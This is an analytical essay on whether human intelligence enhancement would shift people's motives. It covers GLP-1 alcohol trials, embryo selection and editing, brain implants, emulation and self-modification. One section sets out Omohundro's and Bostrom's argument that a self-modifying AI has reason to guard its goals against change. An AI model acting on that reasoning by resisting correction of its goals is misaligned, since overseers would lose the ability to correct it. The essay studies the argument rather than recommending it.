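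In an early trial, exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, did not reduce heavy drinking overall. The trial gave the drug or a placebo to 127 patients, only 58 of whom finished, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* reports that exenatide did reduce the response of reward regions to the sight of alcohol, so a measurable change in the brain need not lead to a change in behaviour.

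*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) compared low doses of semaglutide with a placebo in 48 people who were not trying to drink less. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) tested a full dose in 108 people with obesity who had sought treatment for their drinking, and also offered everyone therapy. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports a third trial, which tested a daily semaglutide tablet in 50 people seeking treatment.

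| Effect of semaglutide compared with placebo | Hendershot and colleagues, 9 weeks | Klausen and colleagues, 26 weeks | Tablet trial, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy drinking days | Larger fall over time | 13.7 percentage points fewer | Fewer |
| Craving in daily life | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Laboratory test | Drank less | None | No significant effect on craving |
| Average alcohol per day, counting dry days | No significant effect | About 16 grams less | No significant effect |

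In the largest trial, patients on semaglutide went from about 17 heavy drinking days in 30 to about five, and patients on placebo went from 17 to about nine. The effect size was 0.57 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.99). If the results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient on the drug would improve more than a randomly chosen patient on placebo roughly two times in three. Blood tests for alcohol matched the patients' reports.

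The laboratory results are less consistent. Hendershot and colleagues offered people their favourite drink and found a medium to large reduction in how much they drank, but only 25 of the 48 provided complete data for that analysis. Psychiatric News' *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026) explains that people in the tablet trial held and smelled their favourite drink for three minutes. Those on semaglutide craved it about as much as the others. This craving was the trial's main outcome, so strictly speaking the trial failed, but the researchers measured it with a single question, which may have been too crude.

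Effects on the use of other drugs are uncertain. Cigarette smoking fell among the 13 smokers in Hendershot's trial but not significantly among the 31 in Klausen's. Cannabis users who took semaglutide in the tablet trial cut down.

Semaglutide seems to reduce how much people drink at a sitting more than how many days they drink. Hendershot and colleagues found no effect on the number of drinking days. Klausen and colleagues estimated about 10 percentage points more alcohol-free days, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. A feeling of having had enough would produce this pattern. If that is the cause, the drug acts on the part of the reward function that already changes with the state of the body, much as the liking for sweetness changes with blood sugar. The learned desire for a beer after work would remain, but a third beer would lose its appeal.

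People on semaglutide may drink less because they feel sick. In Klausen's trial, 57 percent of patients on semaglutide had nausea, compared with 7 percent on placebo. The side effects also let some patients guess which treatment they were getting, which could have influenced their answers. Klausen and colleagues could not tell whether patients were avoiding alcohol itself or its calories. The lower craving scores suggest that motivation changed to some extent, but nausea can also reduce the desire to drink.

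Appetite for food largely returns when people stop taking semaglutide. In a 2022 follow-up by Wilding and colleagues, people regained two thirds of their lost weight within a year of stopping. Nobody knows yet whether appetite for alcohol also returns, because Klausen and colleagues collected no data on drinking after their trial ended (AJMC, 2026).

### Whether people approve of their new desires

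The patients in Klausen's trial had sought help with their drinking before their first injection, so the drug brought their appetite closer to what they already wanted on reflection. Afterwards, those given the drug rated their general and psychological health somewhat higher than the placebo group did, but not their overall quality of life. The people in Hendershot's trial had no plan to cut down but drank less anyway. Hendershot and colleagues did not report whether they were glad of the change.

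Approval of a change is stronger evidence when it comes before the change, because the change can affect a person's judgment as well as their desires. Mr. B. praised his new self while the stimulator was on, and the stimulation also made him more confident. His opinion when the battery was flat would be better evidence, but his doctors recorded only what music he listened to at those times.

Healthy people would also lack some of the reasons patients have to be pleased with the results. Mr. B. had just escaped from 46 years of obsessions and might have welcomed almost any change that came with the relief. His brain, like that of someone with Parkinson's disease, also differed from a healthy one before treatment, so the same current or dose might have a different effect in a healthy volunteer. Suppose a healthy woman agreed to an implant meant to sharpen her memory, then found that she no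 longer cared for her husband's company. She would have no relief from illness to weigh against that loss. By then she might not regard it as a loss, and her husband could reasonably ask the surgeons to switch the implant off for a week before anyone accepted her judgment.

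## Which enhancement methods would alter the motivational structure

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky want companies to stop building ever more capable AI, and hope that enhanced human researchers could then spend years or decades working out how to build it safely. They call people "pre-aligned" on If Anyone Builds It, the website of their 2025 book, because the most intelligent people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else. They think modestly enhanced people would keep essentially ordinary brains and emotions, so they expect no major "human alignment" problem.

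They attach conditions to this: the people should be visibly altruistic before enhancement, their intelligence should rise slowly, and they should work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They still think it is reasonable to worry about a power grab.

It is unclear how much enhancement counts as modest. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded a nonprofit that promotes human genetic engineering, aims for many people seven standard deviations above average. About one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, and a trillion is several times the number of people who have ever lived. The most gifted group whose priorities researchers have surveyed starts at about 3.7 standard deviations above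 average, so its members' ordinary attachments are little evidence of what someone at seven would care about.

### Brain parts that fit one another

Yudkowsky was gloomier in a 2009 essay. He argued that each part of the brain has adapted to the other parts as they now are, so enlarging one puts all the others in conditions that selection never tested. The first change might work, but the fifth would be made to a brain that the first four had taken outside its tested range. He also feared that a person's goals could shift too gradually for her to notice.

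Yudkowsky's main example was Williams syndrome. People with the syndrome lack a small stretch of chromosome 7. They struggle with arithmetic and simple puzzles about shapes, but many speak fluently, and as children they have little of the usual fear of strangers. His explanation, taken from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, was that the back of their cortex is unusually small while the frontal part is closer to normal size, so frontal signals, including some social emotions, have too much influence. If so, a surgeon who enlarged a healthy woman's frontal cortex to improve her planning might also make her far too trusting.

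The friendliness may instead come from a particular gene and have little to do with the brain's proportions. The missing stretch of DNA contains about 26 genes, and mice that lack a working copy of one of them, GTF2I, become more sociable. Brain size also varies a good deal among healthy people without causing mental illness. Still, on either explanation, one small genetic change alters both ability and social motives.

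Yudkowsky was arguing against people who casually wished to be a hundred times as intelligent, so the essay doesn't strictly contradict what he and Soares now say about modest enhancement. But a change that affects test scores only modestly can still upset the balance between two parts of the brain.

### Why people haven't already evolved that way

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, propose testing any enhancement by asking why people haven't already evolved that way if it would be so beneficial. The idea behind the test is often called Algernon's law, after a story in which an operation makes a mouse, and then a man, temporarily brilliant. Someone who can't answer should suspect a hidden drawback. For example, genetic engineers gave a strain of mice called "Doogie" better memories, but the mice also became more sensitive to pain. Brains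 score pain as bad, so the engineers apparently altered a reward function while trying to improve memory.

Sometimes evolution did not produce an enhancement because of constraints that have since eased. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and a newborn's brain uses about 60 percent. In the past, faster brain growth could have starved a child or killed the mother in childbirth. Now food is plentiful and surgeons can deliver large-headed babies.

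Evolution may instead have been unable to produce the change. It can't make silicon chips, and it is slow. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a gene variant raising fitness by 0.1 percent needs 9,200 generations, or roughly 230,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 copies of the gene to half of them. Benson-Tilsen adds that natural selection doesn't remove all harmful mutations, so deliberate selection could remove more of them.

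People may also simply want something other than fitness. Contraception lowers fitness, and most of its users are glad of it.

Some of these answers are more reassuring about motives than others. If extra intelligence only requires more calories, a person can eat more, and removing harmful mutations mostly repairs the design people already have. But if a change was selected against because it lowered fitness, it may have done so by altering motives. Suppose a gene variant made its carriers brilliant but less interested in other people, so that they had fewer children. Selection would have kept the variant rare, but a company looking for intelligence would pick it out.

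Enhancing attention could alter motives more subtly. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that ancestral people needed to keep watching for predators and enemies, whereas office workers need to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours. An enhancement could improve concentration by making a person notice less around her. She might then miss a colleague's distress and so care less about it.

An enhancement can also be meant to change motives. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Greater compassion probably lowered fitness in the past, since a compassionate man might spare an enemy who later came back. Many people would now welcome being more compassionate, so the drug passes the test, which is a rule of thumb about hidden drawbacks. An enhancement can therefore pass the test and still change what people want.

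### Choosing among embryos

Companies already sell embryo selection. Parents who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos, and a company can read the DNA of each one and calculate a polygenic score like those researchers used in Iceland and Britain. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, names four American companies that offer this: Genomic Prediction, Nucleus Genomics, Herasight and Orchid. CBS News reports in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* that Nucleus's predictions include intelligence. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said current evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of such screening.

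The gains are probably small. Porneso estimates that these scores explain about 10 percent of the variation in a trait on average. The variance of scores among siblings is half that among strangers, so if the estimate holds for IQ, the standard deviation of scores among one couple's embryos would be 15 × √(0.10 × 0.5), or about 3.4 IQ points. The best of ten embryos would then be about 5 points above the couple's average. The real gain is probably smaller, since scores tend to predict less well within families and some embryos never lead to a birth.

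Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports a more optimistic projection from Nucleus's model, a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest, choosing the highest would gain about 7 points over an average embryo. Critics dispute the model's accuracy.

Embryo selection doesn't change any embryo's DNA, so the couple could have had the same child without it. Her genes influence both her reward function and her ability to learn, but the combination is no more unusual than it would have been in her siblings. Value drift in the usual sense can't occur, because an embryo has no earlier wants to drift from. The motives of a whole generation could still shift slightly if many parents chose embryos in the same way. The size of the shift would depend on which other traits are associated with genes for intelligence.

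### Traits that go with genes for intelligence

A genetic correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far the gene variants that raise one trait also tend to raise another. The values below are rounded from large studies such as Savage and colleagues (2018), which analysed the DNA and cognitive test results of about 270,000 people. The last column estimates how far each trait would move if someone used genes to raise intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points.

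| Trait | Genetic correlation with intelligence | Shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 0.25 | +0.75 |
| Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress) | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Symptoms of depression | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | −0.35 | −1.05 |

The shift in the other trait is three times its correlation with intelligence. This assumes that both traits are equally heritable and that the variants are chosen only for their effect on intelligence. It also assumes that the correlation reflects genes that affect both traits, and that it stays the same far outside the measured range.

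Most of these side effects would be welcome. For example, an average child would become calmer than about 73 percent of people. But autism would become more common. Geneticists usually assume that people are diagnosed when an underlying tendency passes a threshold. If 1 percent of children pass it now, a shift of 0.75 standard deviations would raise that to about 6 percent. Some psychologists think autistic people find social approval less rewarding than others do, though other psychologists and many autistic people dispute this. If the claim is even partly true, a few more children in every hundred would lack much of the ordinary wish to be admired.

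Estimates of genetic correlations between traits are shaky, partly because of how people choose partners. If intelligent people tend to marry calm people, their children inherit genes for both, and the two traits become genetically correlated even if no gene affects both. In that case, adding variants for intelligence would not affect calmness. Border and colleagues (2022) found that such partner choices inflate many published genetic correlations.

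Parents could also select against a side effect. With perfect knowledge of the genes involved, keeping the tendency to autism constant would multiply the gain in intelligence by √(1 − 0.25²), reducing it only slightly, from 3 standard deviations to about 2.9. But companies can only hold constant what they can measure, and nobody has a good polygenic score for loyalty or for pleasure in other people's success.

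Embryo selection would produce much smaller shifts. A gain of 5 points is a third of a standard deviation, so the side effects would be about a ninth of those in the table. Even twice that gain would shift children's motives by far less than siblings' motives ordinarily differ.

The choice of score matters too. Scores for schooling rest on larger samples than scores for intelligence, because far more people in genetic studies have reported their years of schooling than have taken an intelligence test. Demange and colleagues (2021) estimated that 57 percent of the genetic influence on schooling is unrelated to cognitive ability. This part is associated with personality traits, including greater openness to experience, and with a higher risk of some psychiatric disorders. Parents who chose an embryo by its score for schooling would therefore also be selecting for motives, even if they did not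 intend to.

Porneso points out that scores also depend on the period their data come from. A score for educational achievement based on sixteenth-century women would predict nothing today. Present scores favour children who would have done well in the schools their parents' generation attended, and so favour whatever patience or obedience those schools rewarded.

### Editing embryos

Editing could change more than selection can. A standard CRISPR editor cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen place and relies on the cell to repair the break. A newer technique, base editing, swaps a single letter and cuts only one strand, so the repair has fewer ways to go wrong. Scientists can inject the editor into an egg with the sperm, or soon afterwards, so that the change can reach every later cell. A child born from the edited embryo could pass the change on to her own children.

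Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* describes an experiment that a Columbia University team made public in 2026. The team used base editing on single-cell embryos to change genes that affect cholesterol and blood. The embryos had no large deletions, but most were mosaics, meaning their cells carried different versions of the DNA. When the researchers delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein, the embryos stopped developing. The team called clinical use premature.

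Nobody can legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States, because Congress attaches a rider to each year's spending bills that stops regulators from considering such pregnancies. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes several startups that hope to edit embryos anyway, some of them perhaps abroad. One, Origin Genomics, says it will work only in the United States and only on severe inherited diseases. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company was still testing its technology in cells in September 2026.

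Forecasts for embryo editing differ widely. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry said that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos within one or two years. Three professional societies estimated that just understanding the risks would take much more than a decade. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) opposes any use for at least ten years.

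Intelligence would be much harder to edit than cholesterol because it depends on a huge number of genetic variants with tiny effects. Benson-Tilsen nevertheless thinks germline engineering, which changes the DNA that children inherit, is the method that will work. His calculation starts from a genetic score that explains about a ninth of the variation in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is about √(1/9), or a third. A genome ten standard deviations above average on the score would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

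To make such a genome, scientists could edit stem cells many times. They could also put cells through repeated rounds of the gene-shuffling that produces eggs and sperm, keeping the best cells each time. The main obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to reset the chemical marks that control which genes these cells use, so that the cells could develop into a healthy baby.

The side effects in the table would then matter, and Yudkowsky's old worry would apply more strongly. Millions of people carry each variant without having strange motives, but no one alive has anything like the whole set. No one has tested whether the effects simply add up in a genome so far from average, so the child might gain 50 points, or noticeably fewer, along with changes that no table of correlations predicts.

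Mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit, is a further problem. Doctors can safely test only a few cells, and those may not match the rest. Editing might change the cells that go on to form most of the cortex but miss many of those that form the hypothalamus. The two regions would then have different versions of the same gene, and the parents might learn of it only from how the child behaved.

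In other respects, an edited child would be better off than an enhanced adult, since she would grow up with her abilities and would have no marriage or convictions for the enhancement to disturb.

### Editing adult brains

Doctors already edit some patients' cells. In 2023 American regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that uses CRISPR to edit blood-forming cells. Doctors in Philadelphia later treated a baby's dangerous metabolic disorder by correcting a single letter of DNA in his liver cells.

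The brain is harder to reach, because an editor would have to get into a very large number of neurons without damaging their DNA or provoking the immune system. In 2022 a 27-year-old man with muscular dystrophy died from an immune reaction to the virus that carried his gene therapy. Benson-Tilsen estimates that adult editing could achieve a gain of at most two or three standard deviations, and calls that optimistic. Many of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults, and the childhood periods when the brain learns most easily have passed. According to Undark, a co-founder of the startup Bootstrap Bio has talked of running trials on adults in Próspera, a loosely regulated zone in Honduras. No one has yet used editing to make a healthy adult more intelligent.

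Value drift is a real danger when editing genes in an adult's brain, because she already has wants that she could lose. The same gene is often active in many parts of the brain, so an edit meant to improve memory could also alter how strongly she feels pain, hunger or affection, as apparently happened with the mice. The edits could also reach some regions more than others and upset the balance between them, even if each edit worked as intended. Edits to neurons are normally permanent, whereas doctors can switch off an electrode that changes a patient's tastes.

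A safer design would use a gene editor that works only in certain types of cell and change a few genes at a time, with long pauses between treatments. The patient's friends could then tell the doctors if she seemed to be turning into someone else. This pace would meet Yudkowsky and Soares's condition that enhancement be slow, though the pauses would help only if side effects appeared before the next treatment.

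Benson-Tilsen also mentions treating adults with signalling molecules that might restore a childlike ability to learn, though he hasn't looked into it enough to know whether it makes sense. The treatment would act directly on learning, which could make settled desires easier to replace. A fifty-year-old woman who could learn languages as readily as a four-year-old might also pick up her new friends' values that readily.

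### Implants and linked brains

Brain implants so far are mostly medical. They include electrodes for deep brain stimulation and devices from companies such as Neuralink that let paralysed people control computers. None has made a healthy person much more intelligent.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would help much with hard philosophical problems, because nobody knows how to write software that transforms neural signals in ways a brain can use for thinking. That obstacle may not last, since a program might learn to do this without anyone writing the rules. He is more hopeful about connecting neurons to other neurons, because brains can already use signals from one another's cells.

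One version would use electrodes to add connections between distant regions of the same brain. Long-distance wiring makes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, so he suspects that fast communication between regions matters greatly to human thought. He estimates that a major effect would take more than a million connections, while the implants of 2024 had fewer than ten thousand. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so simply adding more of them would not work.

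Electrodes confined to the cortex would not touch the hypothalamus or brainstem. In Steven Byrnes's theory, those older regions score the thoughts that the cortex produces. If so, the reward function would stay the same, but it would have new thoughts to score. The person's desires could change as they might after any large gain in ability. But added connections could also make some existing thoughts much more prominent than others. If wires carried far more signals between the regions she uses for planning, thoughts about her ambitions might fill the idle moments in which she used to remember to call her brother.

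Another version would connect two people's brains. Benson-Tilsen thinks this might need perhaps a hundredth as many connections, though he isn't sure it would help much with difficult thinking. Its effect on motives would depend on what the link carries. Suppose Anna, who finds mathematics dull, is linked to Ben, who loves it. If the link carries only Ben's ideas, Anna's brain judges them by her own standards, much as it would if he explained them aloud. If it also carries his excitement, her brain may start to treat mathematics as rewarding because his does, and her reward function would then depend partly on his.

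Anna might like how the link with Ben changes what she wants. Couples and close friends already change each other's desires, usually slowly enough for either to object. But Anna couldn't easily tell whether she had come to see the beauty of a proof or was feeling Ben's pleasure in it. Unplugging the link for a few weeks would be a reasonable test, though not a conclusive one, since a desire she had learned through the link might persist without it.

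Surgeons might instead add neurons. Benson-Tilsen considers transplanting more than 100 million into a person's brain. That is under 1 percent of the roughly 16 billion in the human cortex, so the effect on the brain's proportions would be slight at first. He warns that the new tissue might not connect properly, and that more neurons may not help if long-distance communication is what limits thought.

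### Brain emulation

To make a brain emulation, scientists would scan a particular person's brain in great detail, work out how its cells behave, and simulate them on a computer. They could then speed up the simulation, add more simulated cells, or try changes on copies and keep those that worked.

Emulating a human brain is a long way off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring map also leaves out much of what cells do. Benson-Tilsen says scientists have some understanding of what happens inside a neuron in under a second, but hardly anyone understands the processes that take longer than about five seconds. He thinks human thought depends on those slow processes.

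He considers value drift much more likely with emulation than with the other methods. His argument goes as follows:

1. The structures beneath the cortex have a particularly large role in what people value.
2. These structures vary more in their physiology than the cortex does, so modelling them accurately takes much more scientific work.
3. Scientists will copy what they can and fill the gaps with whatever makes the emulation function.
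4. So the gaps will fall disproportionately in the parts that matter most to values, and the process that fills them won't resemble a human childhood.

Other work supports the first two steps. Byrnes, too, locates the reward function mainly in a small part of the brain outside the cortex. Asterisk describes the cortex as relatively simple and consistent in structure, given how many things it does. Siletti and colleagues (2023) sorted more than three million cells from human brains by gene activity and found a surprising variety of neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain. A team could therefore model most of the brain's volume well and still know little about what makes its subject happy or sad.

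The third step could go wrong if a scan doesn't reveal, for example, how strongly one group of cells in the hypothalamus responds to being alone. Suppose the team tries ten settings and gives each version of the emulation the same puzzles. One version never gets lonely, so it never stops work to ask for a visitor, and it solves the most puzzles. The team keeps that version, which remembers the woman's whole life and sounds exactly like her but doesn't miss her children. The team never intended to remove that feeling, but the puzzles didn't test for it.

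A careful team could add better tests, such as a visit from the children. It could also compare the emulation's choices with decisions the woman made before the scan, and ask people who knew her well. Researchers could inspect any part of an emulation and restore an earlier version, which they can't do with an edited adult. These checks would catch a missing attachment more easily than a slight change in how much she cares about strangers, since that concern may have come up only a few times in her life.

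The damage from a faulty reward system would depend on what sustains a value. If Alex Turner is right to emphasize habits of thought, the woman's learned love for her children may be stored largely in cortical connections that the scan copied well, so it could last for some time. If Byrnes is right that values need continuing support, her love might fade within weeks. An emulation running at a hundred times normal speed would live through those weeks in a few hours, before the team had finished its first round of tests.

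An emulation also has no stomach, heartbeat or hormones unless someone simulates them. The hypothalamus responds to all of these, so the emulation's designers would have to decide how hungry, tired or warm the emulated person should feel. Without the need to eat or sleep, that person might lose desires that had organized most of their days. Competition between copies would put further pressure on the copies' motives, but it could begin only once emulations work.

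### Wisdom, upbringing and early users

A method could leave the reward function untouched and still produce people with worrying motives, because of who uses it and how they live. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) lists ways human intelligence amplification (HIA) might make an AI disaster more likely. He favours enhancement and wrote the list to test his own view, so he doesn't believe every item on it.

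One worry is that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser, since it will probably target IQ, which is easy to measure. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. Unless the child also gained an adult's self-control, the result would be disastrous. The comparison probably overstates the danger, since intelligent people have roughly average self-discipline and a toddler has hardly any. But Keith Stanovich found that ability is only weakly correlated with patience, which supports a milder version of the worry. Someone who became much better at getting what she wants but only slightly more patient could do considerable damage with the same motives she had before.

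The early users may also be unusual, because many people disapprove of enhancement and those who go ahead will tend not to mind disapproval. Benson-Tilsen suspects they may also be overconfident, reckless or selfish more often than average. Parents pass on some of their personality through genes and example, so their children might share these traits. The cause would be which parents chose enhancement, and the enhancement itself could be harmless.

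This effect should weaken if the method becomes popular, and embryo screening might. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reports that 61 percent of people in one study were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two hypothetical embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. But real screening requires IVF, which is expensive and unpleasant, so for some time the people who use it to select for intelligence will be more unusual than the people surveyed.

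Upbringing may matter more than either of these. Parents who paid for a brilliant child may expect one. Fechtel argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that screening companies press parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. A girl who learns at six that her parents picked her for her score could come to want achievement above everything, even if her reward function were ordinary. Current scores predict ability poorly, so she might also turn out to be average and live with her parents' disappointment.

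Benson-Tilsen notes that society might be worse at teaching values to children with very large enhancements, finding them friends, and noticing when they lie. If other people persecuted them, they might become antisocial or stop caring about the rest of humanity. Byrnes's Approval Reward would also have less influence on a child with nobody to admire. A child who finds adults slow and her classmates dull might admire only the few others like her, and that small group's values could drift far from everyone else's without any change to their brains.

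Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone, because restricting it to good people would be unfair and impractical. Yudkowsky and Soares want to begin with visibly altruistic people. These positions are compatible if anyone may use the technology but an institution chooses whom to trust with dangerous research. With embryo selection or editing, the institution would have to wait until the children grew up and judge them by how they had treated other people. With adult methods, it could choose altruistic people at the start, but it would have to keep checking them after each treatment, as they got better and better at telling what the examiners hoped to see.

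## Self-modification and selection after enhancement

Once people can alter their own motives, what they want in ten years will depend partly on what they alter now. If some can also copy themselves, the most common motives will eventually be those of whoever makes the most copies. Editing and copying can favor different motives. For example, a woman might edit herself to enjoy life more, then lose her job to someone who enjoys it less and works longer.

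### Why a mind might guard its goals

An AI system that can rewrite itself has good reason to find out exactly what its goals are, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). It also has a reason to keep them:

1. An agent chooses the actions that it expects to serve its present goals best.
2. Its later actions will serve whatever goals it has then.
3. If its goals change, its later actions will probably serve the present ones less well.
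4. So, by its present goals, it has a reason to prevent the change.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the protection of one's goals "goal-content integrity" and limits the argument to final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake. A man who wants to be healthy will drop a diet that doesn't work, because the diet was only a means to health.

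An agent may sometimes have reason to change even its final goals. It might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal that desire to deter its enemies. Someone who wants good business partners might come to value keeping promises for its own sake, if partners can check that she does. She might also have a goal about her own goals, such as wanting to be motivated by compassion.

These cases are common in people, though rare in a cleanly designed machine. Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are.

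People's desires also conflict, which is a deeper problem for the argument for protecting goals. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could drive in circles forever, so she has a reason to remove the loop. But to do that she must reverse at least one of the three preferences, and she can't use the argument to decide which. Three people with the same loop could end up with three different favourite cities. An enhanced person who made her desires consistent would therefore change them, even if she only wanted to satisfy them better.

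People also sometimes want to change what they want. A smoker may wish she had no craving for cigarettes. Removing the craving would protect her considered aims but defeat another of her desires, so the outcome depends on which desire she acts on when she uses the tool. She will usually act on the one she endorses on reflection, and Steven Byrnes thinks that people, on reflection, tend to endorse what their friends admire. Today, a young lawyer whose friends admire ambition may be ashamed of wanting to go home at six, but she still wants to. If she could delete that desire at 25, she would no longer have it at 40, even if by then she had different friends and a child.

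A mind might also edit its reward instead of pursuing the things that used to produce it. Omohundro's example is a chess program that counts its wins. If its goal is a high count, it can simply increase the number, but this would achieve nothing if its goal is to win games. People resemble both programs because they have a reward system that an electrode can stimulate directly, as well as learned desires about friends and children that no electrode would satisfy. In *Embracing competitive developments* (2011), the neuroscientist Randal Koene expects some minds to learn to modify their reward mechanisms to get more reward over time, and thinks humans have already begun.

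### Raising the baseline on purpose

The philosopher David Pearce wants people to do this deliberately. His manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, explains that pain and malaise evolved because they helped genes spread in the ancestral environment, and proposes using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. In a later essay, *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), Pearce predicts that people will rewrite their DNA as they wish and raise the level of well-being to which they return after good or bad events. They would still have better and worse days, but even the worse days would be pleasant.

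If pleasure mainly ranks a person's options, as some economists think, then making every option equally more pleasurable should not change most of her choices. If dinner with a friend scores 3 for pleasure and television scores 1, she would still prefer dinner after 10 is added to both.

Raising a brave person's baseline well-being could make her more cautious when a choice affects how long she lives. Suppose a woman gets 2 units of well-being a year and expects to live another forty years, for a total of 80 units. A mountain expedition would add 20 units on average but has a one in ten chance of killing her, an expected loss of 8 units, so she goes. If her baseline rises to 8 units a year, she has 320 units to lose. The same risk is now an expected loss of 32 units, so she stays home, even though she likes mountains as much as before.

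Another difficulty is that the brain can signal only a limited range of pleasure. If nerve cells can't signal anything above 10, a dinner at 13 and television at 11 would feel the same. Squeezing every experience into the top part of the range would preserve their order but make small differences harder to detect. Pearce insists on better and worse days, which shows that he wants to keep the information that pleasure carries, but an engineer would still have to fit that information within the brain's range.

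Pearce suggests, for example, that a person who improved her memory with the same genetic change as the "Doogie" mice, and became more sensitive to pain as they did, could add a version of another gene, SCN9A, that dulls pain. Mutations that disable SCN9A abolish pain entirely, and people born with them often injure themselves badly without noticing. Pearce acknowledges that the interactions multiply as people change more genes, and that randomized trials would take decades because humans live so long.

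Before any edit, many people would approve of suffering less. Their approval afterwards would be weak evidence that the edit was wise, because a person who feels wonderful has little reason to ask for her old brain back. She might not mind, for example, if she grieved less for her father than she once thought she should.

Pearce thinks leaving human nature alone is the greater danger. He points out that men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, and that people still have an inherited tendency to harm outsiders and now have weapons of mass destruction. That is a serious objection to treating present motives as a safe default. But raising people's baseline mood would not necessarily remove their hostility to outsiders, and cheerful people can fight wars. Reducing hostility would need a separate edit, which would have side effects of its own.

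### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, up to about the level of the most gifted people alive, but rejects radical enhancement, which would go far beyond that. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) quotes his account of "transformative change" as a change in someone's mind or body that warrants a significant change in how she values her experiences, beliefs and achievements.

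*Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) describes Agar's argument against radical enhancement. Agar expects radically enhanced people to find their earlier lives boring and irrelevant, and to forget much of them for that reason. The break could be deep enough to threaten their identity. They might be delighted with the result, but Agar thinks a person should decide by the values she has now. By those values, he argues, it would be imprudent to become someone who no longer cares about most of what she loves.

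*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) describes an enhancement that most readers would probably enjoy. You think more clearly, hear more in music, and feel warmer toward the people you love. You give up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone in a jazz band. By your 170th birthday, you are inventing new kinds of art. Bostrom, like Agar, appeals to things people already value, so they disagree mainly about how much of a person's old life would survive. Even in Bostrom's happy version, you stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends, and you make new friends.

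Blackford replies that people often make choices they know will change their values, such as having children, joining the army or training as doctors, and that most of them welcome some of that change in advance. Agar's conclusion would follow easily if people placed great value on never changing their values, but Blackford doubts that many do.

Blackford admits that the comparison is imperfect. A medical student has met doctors and can see roughly what she will become, but nobody has met a radically enhanced person. Choosing radical enhancement therefore resembles setting off on an open-ended, risky adventure, so he recommends moderate enhancements, with a chance to take stock after each.

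Brennan turns this into a plan in which each generation would enhance itself moderately, live with the results for a long time, and then decide whether to continue. Children would receive some enhancements before birth or in their first years, to keep the later steps moderate for the people who undergo them. Brennan would measure each person's starting point at age two or later. People typically remember nothing from before their third birthday, so a small child has few values or memories to lose. If the only available next step were radical, he would stop.

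This plan answers Agar's worry about individuals fairly well, because no adult becomes disconnected from her own past. It does less for the people who start the process. Brennan concedes that the final generation might care about us roughly as much as we care about *Homo erectus*, and he accepts that loss for the sake of progress. Each generation may vote on the next step, but after ten steps the voters' values are the product of ten enhancements.

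### Self-knowledge and small steps

The essay *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more optimistic. It argues that people can observe and guide their own minds in a way that AI developers can't with an AI, and that values become more stable as this self-knowledge improves. For example, an enhanced woman who noticed she was losing sympathy for foreigners could recognize an old evolved tendency and work against it. Enhancing people in groups would also let them notice one another's oddities.

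The essay uses "value stability" in an unusual sense, to mean being inclined to take some decisive action that gives humanity a long time to reflect, with as little interference in its culture as possible. A person who stopped loving her husband could still be stable in this sense.

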